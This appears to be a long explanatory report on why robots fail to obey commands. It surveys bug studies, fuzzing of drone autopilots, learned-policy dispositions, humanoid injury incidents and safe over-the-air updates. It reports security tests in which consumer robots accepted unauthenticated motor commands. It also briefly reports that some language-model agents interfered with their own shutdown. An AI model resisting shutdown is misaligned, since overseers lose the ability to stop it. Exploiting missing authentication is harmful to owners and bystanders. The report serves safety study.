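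The most common symptom was a crash, with 170 cases, followed by display errors (136), unreliable output from an AI model (104), control anomalies such as jittering arms (89) and hangs (88). In a hang, the program keeps running but stops responding to input, so it is the closest match to an ignored command. In four cases, the AI part of the software could act without permission or gain access it should not have had.

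The study has no category for failed stops, so their share can't be calculated from it. Hangs and control anomalies together make up 177 of the 840 identified symptoms, or 21 per cent. This is close to the ROS figure, but probably by coincidence. At least 230 of the 885 bugs concern simulation, so a hang may affect a training program with no robot attached, and a jittering arm may still stop when told to.

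The raw counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages. Its text gives 316 symptoms specific to embodied AI, but the rows of its table add up to 348. The table's percentages are also based on a total of 941 symptoms, including 101 unknown ones. That total exceeds the 885 bugs because some bugs have more than one symptom.

Liao and colleagues traced only 118 of the 885 bugs, or 13 per cent, to causes specific to embodied AI, such as a faulty model or dataset. The most common cause, with 174 bugs, was a variable given the wrong value, much like the turning speed that the invented StopMove routine did not set to zero.

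Ordinary coding errors also explain nearly all the control anomalies. Of the 89 anomalies, 27 came from wrong values, 27 from misuse of the interfaces between programs, 23 from missing or misused access checks, and two from causes specific to AI. Ordinary coding errors also caused 81 of the 88 hangs. So in these projects, when a robot with a learned controller jerked its arm, the error was usually in conventional code. But the sample contains only behaviour that someone recognised as a bug and reported, and a policy's odd movements are less likely to be reported if nobody can point to a wrong line of code.

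Wrong values are a recurring defect in robot software. PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots used in many drones. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises the first large study of their bugs, in which a team led by Wang sorted 569 issues and found eight drone-specific types, including wrong limits, misused formulas and bad starting values. In *ADGFUZZ* (2026), a different team, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, reviewed 819 ArduPilot reports from a ten-year period. Of the 207 that concerned the program's logic, developers had fixed 58 (28 per cent) by correcting a value assignment.

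### Why these counts do not describe household robots

All of these collections come from public code. Liao and colleagues excluded closed-source systems such as Tesla's Optimus, and a company's public project may not contain the firmware that runs its products. Connection errors are probably rarer in a finished robot vacuum than in these samples. A manufacturer builds thousands of identical machines, so its engineers can choose the channel names once and test them, while ROS developers constantly combine programs that different teams wrote for different robots. But fewer outsiders can inspect closed firmware, so other kinds of defect may survive longer, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

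Public reports also reflect the habits of the people who file them. In the ROS study, 182 of the 449 closed items for the educational robot TurtleBot 4 were labelled as bugs (41 per cent), compared with 164 of 4,731 for Navigation2 (3 per cent). The two teams probably use the label differently, since one project is unlikely to be more than ten times as faulty as the other.

Even a complete list of bugs would not give an accident rate. Suppose a robot has two bugs. One makes it ignore a stop command once in 1,000 hours of use, and the other once in a million hours. Each appears once in a bug collection, although the first causes a thousand times as many ignored stops. An ignored stop also causes an accident only if a person or something breakable is in the way.

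### Causing a fault on purpose

Tests can reach defects that nobody has reported. In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes a fault and measures how the rest of the system responds. For the invented mower described earlier, a test of its response to a frozen program could go like this:

1. The tester writes down the required behaviour, for example that the wheels must stop within half a second if the control program freezes.
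2. With the blade removed and the wheels off the ground, the tester runs the mower normally and records the wheel speed.
3. While the wheels are turning, the tester freezes the control program and notes the time.
4. The tester compares the wheel-sensor record with the requirement.
5. The tester restores the program and repeats the test at other moments and in other modes.

The tester can then try other faults, such as delaying every radio message by three seconds or holding a sensor reading constant. They should also freeze the whole processor, because that would also freeze any watchdog running on it.

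Chen and colleagues recommend testing hardware this way, by switching devices on and off and injecting faults in as many hardware states as possible. Half of the 18 hardware bugs in their sample came from poor device management. In one, the software had assigned the same joint to several controllers, and control of the joint failed.

If the mower passes a fault injection test, it handled the injected faults at the moments they were injected, but the test covers only faults that somebody thought of.

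### Fuzzing a drone until it breaks a rule

Fuzzing widens the search by automatically feeding a system many altered inputs. Traditional fuzzers detect program crashes, which isn't enough for a robot because its software can run without crashing while the machine does something dangerous.

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, gave their fuzzer rules for a vehicle's behaviour. One rule, taken from ArduPilot's documentation, sets four conditions for opening a drone's parachute: the motors must be armed, the drone must not be in flip or acrobatic mode, it must not be climbing, and it must be above a minimum height. The researchers wrote such rules in a logic that includes time, so that a computer could check them continuously.

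The fuzzer first works out which commands, settings and surroundings, such as wind, can affect the rule, so that it doesn't waste time on the others. It then sends one of these inputs to the autopilot, which flies a simulated drone, and calculates how close the drone has come to breaking the rule. For the height condition alone, a simplified version of this distance would be:

distance = height when the parachute opens − minimum height

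If the minimum altitude is 10 metres and the parachute opens at 25, the distance is 15. If it opens at 12 metres, the distance is 2, so the fuzzer keeps changing the inputs in the direction that reduced the distance. At 8 metres the distance is −2, and the drone has broken the rule. The fuzzer then removes inputs one by one to find the shortest sequence that still causes the violation, which helps an engineer find the cause.

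ArduPilot turned out to check the first three parachute conditions improperly. The simulated drone could open its parachute while climbing, and it crashed.

PGFUZZ used 56 rules and 48 hours of testing to find 156 previously unknown bugs in the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. Developers had confirmed 106 of them and patched nine when the paper appeared. Kim and colleagues calculate that earlier methods could not have found 128 of the 156.

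The fuzzer is designed to find violations and tries combinations that an owner might never use, so these numbers do not mean that a drone malfunctions three times an hour. According to the paper, changing settings was enough to cause 77 per cent of the violations, so an owner who keeps the factory settings would probably never see most of them. A confirmed violation proves that a defect can produce the behaviour, at least in simulation, but doesn't show how often owners encounter it.

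The same method would suit a stop button. A tester could give a fuzzer the rule that the invented mower's wheels must stop within half a second of any stop order, and have it vary the mode, position, battery level and joystick input. A simulator can repeat the press far more often than a technician could, and varying the mode would probably reveal that mower's defect quickly.

### Newer tests of drone autopilots

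Fuzzers have to be selective because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones has more than 4,000 settings and simulation variables and 164 commands. The fuzzer ADGFUZZ, which Wang and colleagues presented in February 2026, targets lines of code that assign a value. It uses variable names to select the settings likely to affect each line, and varies only those.

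An old ArduPilot bug shows why such lines are worth testing. The autopilot makes a drone follow an imaginary point that moves ahead of it along the planned route. The code never let this point move at less than 10 per cent of its normal rate, so in a strong wind it could reach the waypoint while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The autopilot would then record the waypoint as reached. Developers fixed the bug by lowering the minimum to zero.

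ADGFUZZ found 87 bugs in three types of vehicle, 78 of them previously unknown. PGFUZZ missed 79 of the 87. Of these bugs, 26 could make the vehicle crash to the ground, 15 made it leave its route, and 46 made the program overrun its memory. Developers have confirmed 16 for fixing. They may not have assessed the other 71 yet, or may consider the settings involved unreasonable, so those reports are not necessarily false alarms.

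Studies also differ in what they count. *RouthSearch* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the three numbers that determine how strongly a drone corrects its position, similar to the stiffness and damping in a robot's joints. ArduPilot allows about 6 million combinations at the step sizes tested. A simulated flight takes hundreds of seconds, and even at 100 seconds each, testing them all in sequence would take 19 years. The method instead uses control theory to estimate where stable settings end and searches near that boundary. In 48 hours it found 3,853 combinations that made the drone misbehave, compared with 449 for PGFUZZ, and it helped detect three bugs. One missing check can let through thousands of bad settings, so the number of failing inputs is a poor measure of the number of defects.

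The most recent study, *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a stop command that fails. It used language models to look for possible logic flaws in the code of PX4 and ArduPilot. Other AI agents then wrote tests, ran them in a simulator and checked the flight logs. The models proposed 428 flaws, but 235 depended on hardware that the simulator could not represent. Of the other 193, the log checker flagged 147. Two experts rejected 40 of these as false alarms, and removing duplicates left 105 flaws.

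One defect affects the command that pauses a PX4 drone during a mission. One program records the pause and switches the displayed mode to "hold", but the program that steers may still have the next waypoint as its target, depending on the order in which the two programs act. If it does, the drone flies on towards the waypoint while the operator's screen shows it holding its position. If the operator paused it to avoid an obstacle, the drone may keep approaching the obstacle. The two programs are poorly synchronised, and because the defect depends on timing, the pause button may work in most tests.

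The study also found a defect in ArduPilot that can make a small motor repeat a movement practically without end. The command that sets the number of repetitions accepts a negative number, which ArduPilot can then misread as a very large positive one.

The count of 105 is based on the two experts' review, not on confirmation by the autopilots' developers, and all the tests took place in simulation. The count may also be too low. In a separate trial, the log checker missed the flaw in six of 25 logs that contained a real one, so some of the 46 proposals it rejected may have been correct.

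### Robots that accept orders from strangers

A robot that takes orders from anyone can be out of its operator's control even if it passes every test of its stop function. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026) reports security tests of three consumer robots: a Hookii lawn mower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell exoskeleton (a powered frame that a person wears). An AI tool did most of the analysis under human guidance, starting with only the product's name and access to the robot. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author of that paper, describes the results.

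The tests found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of which the researchers rated critical. All three robots left important functions open without authentication, a check that the sender is entitled to give orders. The exoskeleton accepted 177 different commands, including some that control its motors, from devices up to 70 metres away. An outsider could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was working. The mowers shared built-in credentials. The researchers reached the maker's server from one mower and confirmed that they could have commanded any of 267 connected machines.

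Missing authentication, usually treated as a security problem, is also a controllability defect. Arbitration can rank a handset above a planner, but if the robot can't distinguish the owner's handset from a stranger's, the stranger's commands get the same rank as the owner's. Giving commands an expiry time doesn't help, because the stranger's commands are new. The owner may press stop and see the robot start again, even though every program is working as written. If the designers never specified an authentication check, this may not strictly be a bug, because the software meets its specification. The fault is then in the design and affects every unit sold.

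Bug collections contain few cases of missing authentication, partly because developers report functions that stop working, and a robot without authentication still works for its owner. Testers therefore have to look for the missing check. In the embodied AI study, unauthorised access or action accounts for four of 840 symptoms.

Three robots are too few to estimate what share of products on the market have the defect, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Even if they had, finding the defect in all three would not show that nearly every product has it. If 60 per cent of products did, the chance of finding it in three out of three would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. The results show what the researchers were able to do, not that strangers have taken over robots in people's homes. IOActive also sells security testing for robots, and its partner Alias Robotics developed the AI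 tool, so both companies benefit if makers are worried. The seriousness of the flaws should therefore be confirmed independently, although a maker can easily check a specific claim such as unauthenticated motor control.

The researchers contacted all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research at that time.

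## Experiments on learned behaviour: telling a bug from a disposition

A robot with a learned policy can make a dangerous movement even if its code contains no error. The movement then comes from the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading the code won't explain the movement, so engineers have to experiment on the policy and examine how they trained it.

### How a reward shapes a movement

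In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A recovery policy gets a fallen robot back on its feet, so each attempt starts with a virtual robot lying on the floor. The policy sets the joint targets, the simulator works out how the body moves, and a formula turns the result into a score called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. The first attempts are nearly random, so training takes many attempts. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used about five billion simulation steps to train a G1 to get up.

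Walking is easier to reward, because the formula can compare the robot's speed with the requested speed at almost every step. A robot that is getting up may have to tilt its torso down before it can rise, so its progress is harder to score. This invented formula is about the simplest that would work:

reward = height + uprightness − 0.1 × effort

Suppose an attempt lasts 10 seconds and the simulator calculates the reward once a second. For simplicity, height and uprightness each count as 0 until the robot is standing and 1 afterwards, and staying up takes no effort. One policy gets the robot up gently in six seconds, with an effort of 1. Another makes the robot swing a leg for momentum and gets it up in two seconds, with an effort of 5.

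Gentle rise: 4 × 2 − 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 7.4

Fast rise: 8 × 2 − 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 15

Training favours the fast rise. If the swinging leg hits a bystander, the total is still 15, because the formula has no penalty for hitting someone. If the engineers subtract 20 for a hit, the fast rise scores −5 and training favours the gentle one.

This penalty works only if the simulator contains people to hit. The policy also needs a way to detect them, and research policies for getting up often have none. The policy that He and colleagues trained senses only the robot's own tilt, rotation and joints, as does the one in Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*. With those inputs, a penalty could make the robot gentler everywhere, but it couldn't make the robot hold back a leg specifically when someone is standing nearby.

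Real rewards have many more terms. In the first of two training stages, He and colleagues gave points for the height of the body and head, for gaining height and for standing on the feet. They subtracted points for using energy, for exceeding the limits of the motors and joints, and for moving the left and right sides differently. None of the terms in that stage concerns a person. The robot learned to get up in less than a second. The researchers considered this unsafe, so they slowed the motion to eight seconds and trained a second policy to imitate it under stricter limits. They also report "safety" scores, but these measure how close the motors and joints come to their limits, so they reflect the risk to the robot and not to the people around it.

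Huang and colleagues found that rewards alone tended to produce violent, jerky motions, with the robot striking the ground hard and bouncing. They added a limit on how far each joint target could be from the joint's present angle:

target angle = present angle + β × policy output

The policy output lies between −1 and 1, and β shrinks during training. With the stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian from an earlier example, the spring term of the torque rule can reach 100 newton-metres if β is 1, but only 30 if β is 0.3. A limit like this reduces the force of a blow whatever the policy has learned, though it may also leave the robot too weak to get up.

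### Four causes of an unwanted movement

When a robot with a learned policy kicks out, the cause may be any of the following, or several together.

- A coding error, where the code departs from its specification. An update might deliver the policy's inputs in the wrong order, for example.
- An omission, where the code follows the specification but the specification or reward leaves something out, such as a penalty for hitting people.
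- An unfamiliar input, where the robot meets a situation unlike anything in its training and the policy's output is close to a guess.
- A disposition, where training has produced a stable tendency that nobody specified and that appears in many situations.

He and colleagues describe a harmless disposition in their G1, which sometimes raised its hands for balance in a way that looked unnatural. None of their reward terms specifically rewarded raised hands, but the movement was compatible with them. They acknowledge that such rewards are underspecified, meaning that many different movements can score well.

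An omission often lets a disposition develop, so the two are easy to confuse. A useful test is whether a competent engineer could have predicted the behaviour by reading the reward. Anyone who looks for a penalty for hitting people can see that it's missing, but nobody could have predicted the raised hands from the reward. Every reward leaves out almost everything in the world, so "omission" is a helpful diagnosis only if the missing item was foreseeable, as a person standing near a public performance surely is.

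### The man injured in February 2026

In February 2026, a Unitree G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China and hit a man in the nose. Landymore reports in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* that the man, apparently the robot's operator, had tried to grab it to stop it from tipping over. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage on X, wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and kicked the man while trying to get up. If he is right, the main cause is an omission from the reward. Ta Nea instead reports that the robot's limbs hit the man as it fell. In that case, a recovery policy may not have been running. The robot may have been moving its limbs to stay upright, or they may have been falling with the rest of it.

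A robot's movements to restore its balance can look like an attack. In 2025, an H1 lurched towards an older person at a lantern festival. According to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025), the robot had most likely tripped over part of the barrier and flailed to regain its balance.

Eren Chen's explanation is plausible, but he gives no evidence from the robot's software. He says he works for Booster Robotics, a rival manufacturer. "Whatever it takes" also overstates how the published recovery policies work, because their training penalises energy use, torque and joint speed. Unitree has not published the reward for its own policy. In early 2025, the G1's factory routine for getting up wasn't learned, and it doesn't sound like thrashing. According to He and colleagues, it played back a hand-designed movement in three phases and took nearly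 11 seconds.

Unitree may have replaced that routine by the time of the injury. In a September 2025 post reproduced by Robotic Gizmos, the company announced an "Anti-Gravity" mode in which the G1 quickly gets back up after a fall. Nothing published shows whether the robot that hit the man was using it.

Landymore observes that G1s in other videos often thrash when they fall, though not always. If that holds in general, it's evidence of a tendency shared by many units rather than a defect in one robot. But shared videos are a biased sample, so measuring how often G1s thrash would require making them fall repeatedly under controlled conditions.

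The robot's log could probably show when the blow happened and which controller was active. If the motors were producing little torque at the moment of contact, the leg was just falling. If the balance controller was active, the robot had not yet started to get up. Some newer designs would make the log harder to interpret. *A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) trains a single policy both to perform martial-arts movements and to recover from falls, so there may be no change of mode to show when the performance ended and the recovery began.

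### The humanoid that thrashed on its tether

The tethered humanoid of July 2025 is a clearer case because someone who was there gave a technical explanation. REK, an American company that stages robot fights, had hung a Unitree robot from a small crane, and the robot flailed its arms and legs until the crane collapsed. According to Futurism, REK's Cix Liv later wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", and advised others against it.

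This is an example of an unfamiliar input. A whole-body policy controls the arms, legs and torso together, and in training it normally learns to balance by pushing against the floor. On a tether, the leg has no floor to push against. A push may do nothing to correct the tilt, or it may set the body swinging, which changes the tilt reading and leads to another, possibly larger, push. The robot then looks as if it has a stuck sensor, although all its sensors may be working. Liv didn't describe the movement in this detail, so the mechanism is an inference from how such policies work.

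The software may also have omitted a check. A program could confirm that the feet are carrying weight before it starts a walking policy, and REK's robot either had no such check or had one that didn't work. Liv blamed human error, which is fair if the instructions warned against starting the policy in the air. But a company that knows its robots will hang from cranes during setup can foresee the mistake and block it in software.

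VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* notes that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked viewers to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Futurism calls the robot a G1, but VnExpress and the OECD call it an H1. According to Supercar Blondie's *'Fighter' humanoid robot sparks safety concerns after it lashes out in mid-air*, Liv said that the robot had only a "networked" kill switch, so stopping it would have depended on a working network connection.

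Liv's explanation is easy to test. An engineer could run the same policy on the same model, both safely suspended in the air and with its feet on the floor, and compare the two. Liv would probably be right if the robot thrashed only in the air, but the tether would be a poor explanation if it also thrashed on the floor.

### Swapping the weights and the code

Suppose a humanoid sometimes kicks out while getting up, and its maker's engineers have a new version of the software with both new code and newly trained weights. To find out which of the two affects the kicking, they can test them separately in a swap test.

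They can't simply feed the policy a recording of the old sensor readings, as the engineer did with the mower's messages. Different weights move the robot differently, which changes every later reading. Instead, each replay puts the robot back into the same starting posture, usually in a simulator, and lets it move from there. The engineers run the same 200 starting situations with each combination. These counts are invented:

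| Weights | Code | Unwanted movements in 200 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40 |
| Old | New | 38 |
| New | Old | 2 |

Replacing the code reduced the count of unwanted movements only from 40 to 38 out of 200. With a true rate of 20 per cent, such a count typically varies by about six through chance alone (√(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 5.7), so chance could easily explain the drop. Replacing the weights cut the count to 2, a drop far too large to be chance. The unwanted movement therefore depends on the old weights.

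This result can still mislead. Suppose the specification requires the code to pass joint targets to the motors within 10 milliseconds, but a coding error in both the old and new versions delays them by 60 milliseconds. The old weights were trained without any delay, so the robot overcorrects and kicks. The new weights were trained with random delays of up to 100 milliseconds, a range that Huang and colleagues used, so the robot handles the delay. The counts would match those in the table, and the engineers would blame the weights and leave the error in the code. To catch this, they could correct the delay and run the old weights again.

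The table also omits the combination the maker plans to sell, new weights with new code. If that combination produced 45 unwanted movements, the two new parts would be incompatible, even though each seemed harmless when paired with an old one. The engineers should also count how often the robot gets up, because a policy that leaves it lying on the floor will score well on kicking too.

Even a sound swap test shows only that the cause is in the weights. An omission from the reward, an unfamiliar starting posture or a disposition could each produce the same counts.

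### Varied situations, changed rewards and repeated training

Testing the robot in many situations helps to show whether a behaviour comes from an unfamiliar input or a disposition. If a humanoid kicks only when it starts with one arm trapped under its body, and its training never included that posture, the unfamiliar posture is probably the cause. If it also kicks on carpet, on grass and after a gentle push, it has a broader tendency to kick.

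He and colleagues showed how much the training situations matter. They trained one policy from a single lying posture and another from thousands, then tested both in simulation from postures that neither had been trained on. From face-up postures, the first policy succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts and the second in 95 per cent. From face-down postures, the rates were 30 and 92 per cent. The first policy would look faulty in such a comparison even if both had the same code and reward.

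Their work also shows why a swap test in a simulator needs checking on a real robot. A policy trained with a simplified model of the G1's body shape succeeded in 94 per cent of simulated attempts from a face-up position. It failed all five attempts on a real G1 on a flat floor. The researchers think the body touched the ground in ways the policy's training had not included.

To test for an omission in the reward, engineers can change one term, retrain the policy and see whether the movement disappears. Popular Science describes Disney research that rewarded a policy for falling with less impact. After thousands of simulated falls, the researchers tripped the real robot with a stick from several directions, and it showed no noticeable damage. Changing the reward can therefore change how a robot falls. But this reward protects the robot, which could land softly and still hit someone with its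 arm.

Adding a term to the reward can also have side effects. A robot that loses 20 points for hitting a person might learn to stay on the floor, where it earns no points for standing but avoids the risk of the penalty. Engineers have to check the whole movement after every change to the reward, not just the part they wanted to fix.

Two hundred replays measure how often one set of weights produces the kick, while training the policy again from different random starting weights shows whether the same reward and simulator tend to produce kicking policies. If all five new policies kick, the training setup almost certainly encourages it. If only one does, the maker might solve the problem by choosing one of the other four. Five runs can miss the tendency, however. If 30 per cent of training runs produced a kicking policy, the chance of seeing none in five would still be about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

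### Robots that carry out a familiar task instead

The most relevant early experiments on learned tendencies used simulated agents, not physical robots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, often passing the coin. The reward was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no way to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

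Shah and colleagues reached a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When tested with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it followed the partner anyway and lost points. A policy can therefore learn such a disposition even when the reward omits nothing, because what it learns also depends on the situations it was trained in.

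Langosco and colleagues distinguish failures of capability from failures of goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises this as the difference between how competently an agent pursues a target and whether the target is valid. A robot that reaches for the right cup but drops it has a capability problem, while one that skilfully picks up the wrong cup has a goal problem. The goal problem is worse for controllability because the robot appears to be working.

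Recent experiments find both kinds of failure in vision-language-action models. These policies take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements, usually of a robot arm. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such policies on 50 simulated tasks in *From Intention to Execution*. They found that policies in unfamiliar situations often attempted a sensible action but carried it out badly, which is mainly a failure of capability.

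In other tests, the robot pursued the wrong goal. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model trained to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket did nearly the same thing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. With the bottle gone, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle had been. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, and in nearly all cases the arm still went for the original one.

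Ordinary tests can miss that a robot is ignoring its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8 per cent for a version trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to those in training that a robot could usually pick the right task without using the operator's words.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what a model does instead of the requested task by running the model π0.5 through 381 tests with altered scenes or instructions. The arm followed a movement familiar from training in 69 per cent of tests, did what the new situation required or came close in 27 per cent, and moved incoherently in only 4 per cent. A second person labelled 117 of the tests and mostly agreed about which movements were familiar. Nvidia's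 GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar result, with familiar movements in 73 per cent of tests.

In nine tests, the researchers swapped the target with another object and also shifted that object from the target's old place. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object, so it was not blindly repeating a recording. Vision guided the details of the movement, while habit, in the sense of a disposition, determined which task the arm performed.

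Chen and colleagues then ran a test close to a swap test inside the model. While the arm was working, they took the internal state that the action part reads and replaced it with the state from another task. They left the scene, the instruction and the weights unchanged. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. This is good evidence that the internal state influences which object the arm approaches. However, the arm didn't complete the other task in any run, so replacing the state wasn't enough to produce the whole behaviour.

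Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked whether such a model fails to locate the object or locates it and goes elsewhere. They moved the requested object in simulated scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always went to the object's original position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, or 29 by a stricter count that excludes places the arm might have reached out of habit.

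In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm by two routes. One passes through the parts of the model that process the image, and the other goes directly to the part that produces movements. The researchers blocked each route in turn:

| Condition | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So the model used the image to find the object, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the object's old position. With the objects in their original positions, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts when the direct route was blocked. A tester who never moved the objects would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

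Zhang and colleagues also reduced the tendency without retraining. At each step, their method strengthens the effect of the image route and removes the effect of the direct route. Task success with moved objects rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. A swap test could mislead an engineer here too. The robot would make fewer errors with the new code and the old weights, so the engineer might conclude that the old code had a bug, when the new code was compensating for a tendency the model had learned.

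Most of these experiments used simulated arms and a few related sets of tasks, and several models had learned from demonstrations that paired each instruction with a narrow range of movements. A household robot with more varied training might do better. The experiments show that an instruction can reach a learned policy intact and still fail to determine what the robot does, but none tested whether a robot obeys an order to stop. Outside robotics, Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language-model agents interfered with their own shutdown during a task, although ambiguous instructions about which order took priority may explain at least part of the result.

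### Is a learned tendency a defect?

Infobae, an Argentine news site, reviewed several viral videos of robots hitting people and attributed them to technical faults or programming errors, not to a decision by the device. There is a good argument for treating every case this way, including learned behaviour. Engineers chose the reward and the training situations, and the company decided to sell the result. Every unit with the same weights has the same tendency, just as every copy of a program has the same systematic fault. Makers could also use a separate category for learned behaviour as an excuse, because "the robot learned it" sounds like something nobody could have prevented.

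Infobae is right that the robots made no decision, but that doesn't mean a programmer made an error. In one of its examples, a robot in a shop in Saratov, Russia, began kicking and swinging its arms after a customer pushed it. An employee may have started a stored routine, the push may have triggered a balance response, or the code may have had a bug. "Technical fault" is too broad a description for an engineer to know what to repair.

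The case for treating dispositions separately from coding errors is that engineers find and correct them differently. Engineers can check a coding error against a specification and usually fix it by correcting a line of code. A disposition has no such specification or line, and they detect it by measuring how often it appears over many trials. More training of the same kind may not remove it. When Chen and colleagues varied the amount of original training data from a quarter to all of it, success in scenes that required a different action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in familiar ones. Adding variety helped much more. They gave two models 400 demonstrations each and tested them on a real robot arm with objects in new positions. The model trained on paired scenes that required different actions for the same instruction succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 for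 the other model.

For responsibility, the first view is more convincing. A person with a broken nose has the same complaint whether the kick came from a missing line or a learned tendency, and in both cases only the maker could have prevented it. For repair, the second view is more useful, because the causes require different work:

| Cause | Main repair | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Correct the code | Replay the failure with the old weights |
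| Omission | Add the missing term to the reward, with any sensor it needs, and retrain | Place a dummy within reach of the robot |
| Unfamiliar input | Add the situation to training, or stop the policy from running in it | Repeat that situation and others close to it |
| Disposition | Change the training situations or reward, and limit the movement from outside the policy | Measure the rate across many situations |

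A maker should still look for a coding error before it attributes a fault to a disposition. Coding errors caused nearly all the control anomalies among the embodied AI bugs described earlier, and they are usually cheaper to fix.

Retraining can also damage working behaviour. In an early attempt to break their model's habit, Chen and colleagues added mirrored scenes that required a different movement but looked much like the originals to the camera. Success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. A maker that retrains a policy to stop a robot kicking therefore has to test walking, turning and stopping again before releasing the new policy. In the meantime, a programmed limit on joint torque, or a check that the feet are on the ground, can reduce the danger without changing the weights.

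## Update histories: how makers correct robots over the air

After engineers correct the code or retrain the policy, the maker still has to get the fix to every robot it has sold. An over-the-air update can do that overnight, but it can spread a new defect just as fast. Makers reduce this risk with checks before, during and after installation.

### From the repair to the robot

In the invented case of the mower that kept driving when told to stop, the engineer gave stop orders priority over the planner in every mode. Suppose the maker now wants to send the corrected software to 100,000 mowers.

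The mower maker's engineers start with regression tests, which check that what worked in the old version still works in the new one. One test replays the messages from the owner's lawn and checks that the wheels stop. Another pushes the joystick towards a pond in boundary mode and checks that the mower stays on its path, as it did with the faulty change. A careful team adds a test for every failure it repairs, so that the same mistake can't come back unnoticed.

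The maker then signs the update. A program reduces the file to a short number, its fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. The program combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce a digital signature. Each mower holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If the file has been altered, the check fails and the mower rejects it. A successful check shows that the file came from the maker and arrived intact, but it doesn't show that the update is free of faults.

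The mower downloads the file and installs it in a spare slot, a second area of memory large enough for a complete copy of the software. The version in use stays untouched in its own slot. The mower then restarts, and a small program called the bootloader chooses which slot to run:

```
at every start:
    if a new version is on trial and has attempts left:
        use up one attempt
        start the new version
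    else:
        start the last confirmed version

when the new version passes its health check:
    mark it as confirmed
```

The health check might confirm that every program is running, that every sensor responds and that a test stop order, sent while the motors have no power, sets the commanded wheel speed to zero. If the new version keeps crashing before it finishes the check, it runs out of attempts and the bootloader automatically rolls back to the old version.

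A one-minute health check finds only defects that appear within that minute. It would have missed the mower's original defect, which appeared only in boundary mode.

Rollback can also go wrong. If the new version has converted the saved map of the garden to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it, so the mower should keep a copy of the old map. An attacker could also install an old version with a known weakness, because old versions still carry valid signatures. Makers can prevent this by having robots reject anything older than a minimum version. But once the maker raises that minimum, it can't return its own robots to versions below it either, so it should wait until the new version has worked reliably in use.

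### If the power fails midway

With two slots, a power failure rarely does lasting harm, because the robot always has one complete version.

| Power fails during | Contents of memory | Next start |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Old version and part of the new file | Old version, which resumes the download |
| Installation | Old version and a half-written spare slot | Old version, which repeats the installation |
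| Health check | Both versions, the new one unconfirmed | New version until its attempts run out, then the old one |

An update is most vulnerable when the robot changes the record that tells the bootloader which slot to use. If power fails while the robot is overwriting its only copy of this record, the bootloader may have two working software versions but no valid record of which to start. Designers avoid this by keeping two copies of the record, each with a checksum and a serial number. The robot changes one copy at a time, and the bootloader uses the newest copy whose checksum is correct.

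### Motor drivers and moving robots

A robot's main computer usually has enough memory for two copies of its software, but a motor driver runs on a much smaller chip that may have room for only one copy of its firmware. To update such a driver, the main computer has to erase the old copy and send the new one over the robot's internal wiring. If power fails partway through, the driver has no working firmware.

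Recovery then depends on the driver's own bootloader. If it sits in a protected part of the chip, the main computer can send the firmware again after the restart. If the update was also replacing the bootloader, a technician may have to open the robot and connect a programming tool to the chip.

This risk grows with the number of motors. Suppose a robot dog has 12 motor drivers and each driver update has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving the driver unusable. Across 100,000 robots:

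100,000 robots × 12 drivers ÷ 10,000 = 120 unusable drivers

An update that worked 99.99 per cent of the time would leave the maker with about 120 robots to repair by hand, because nearly all the failures would be in different robots.

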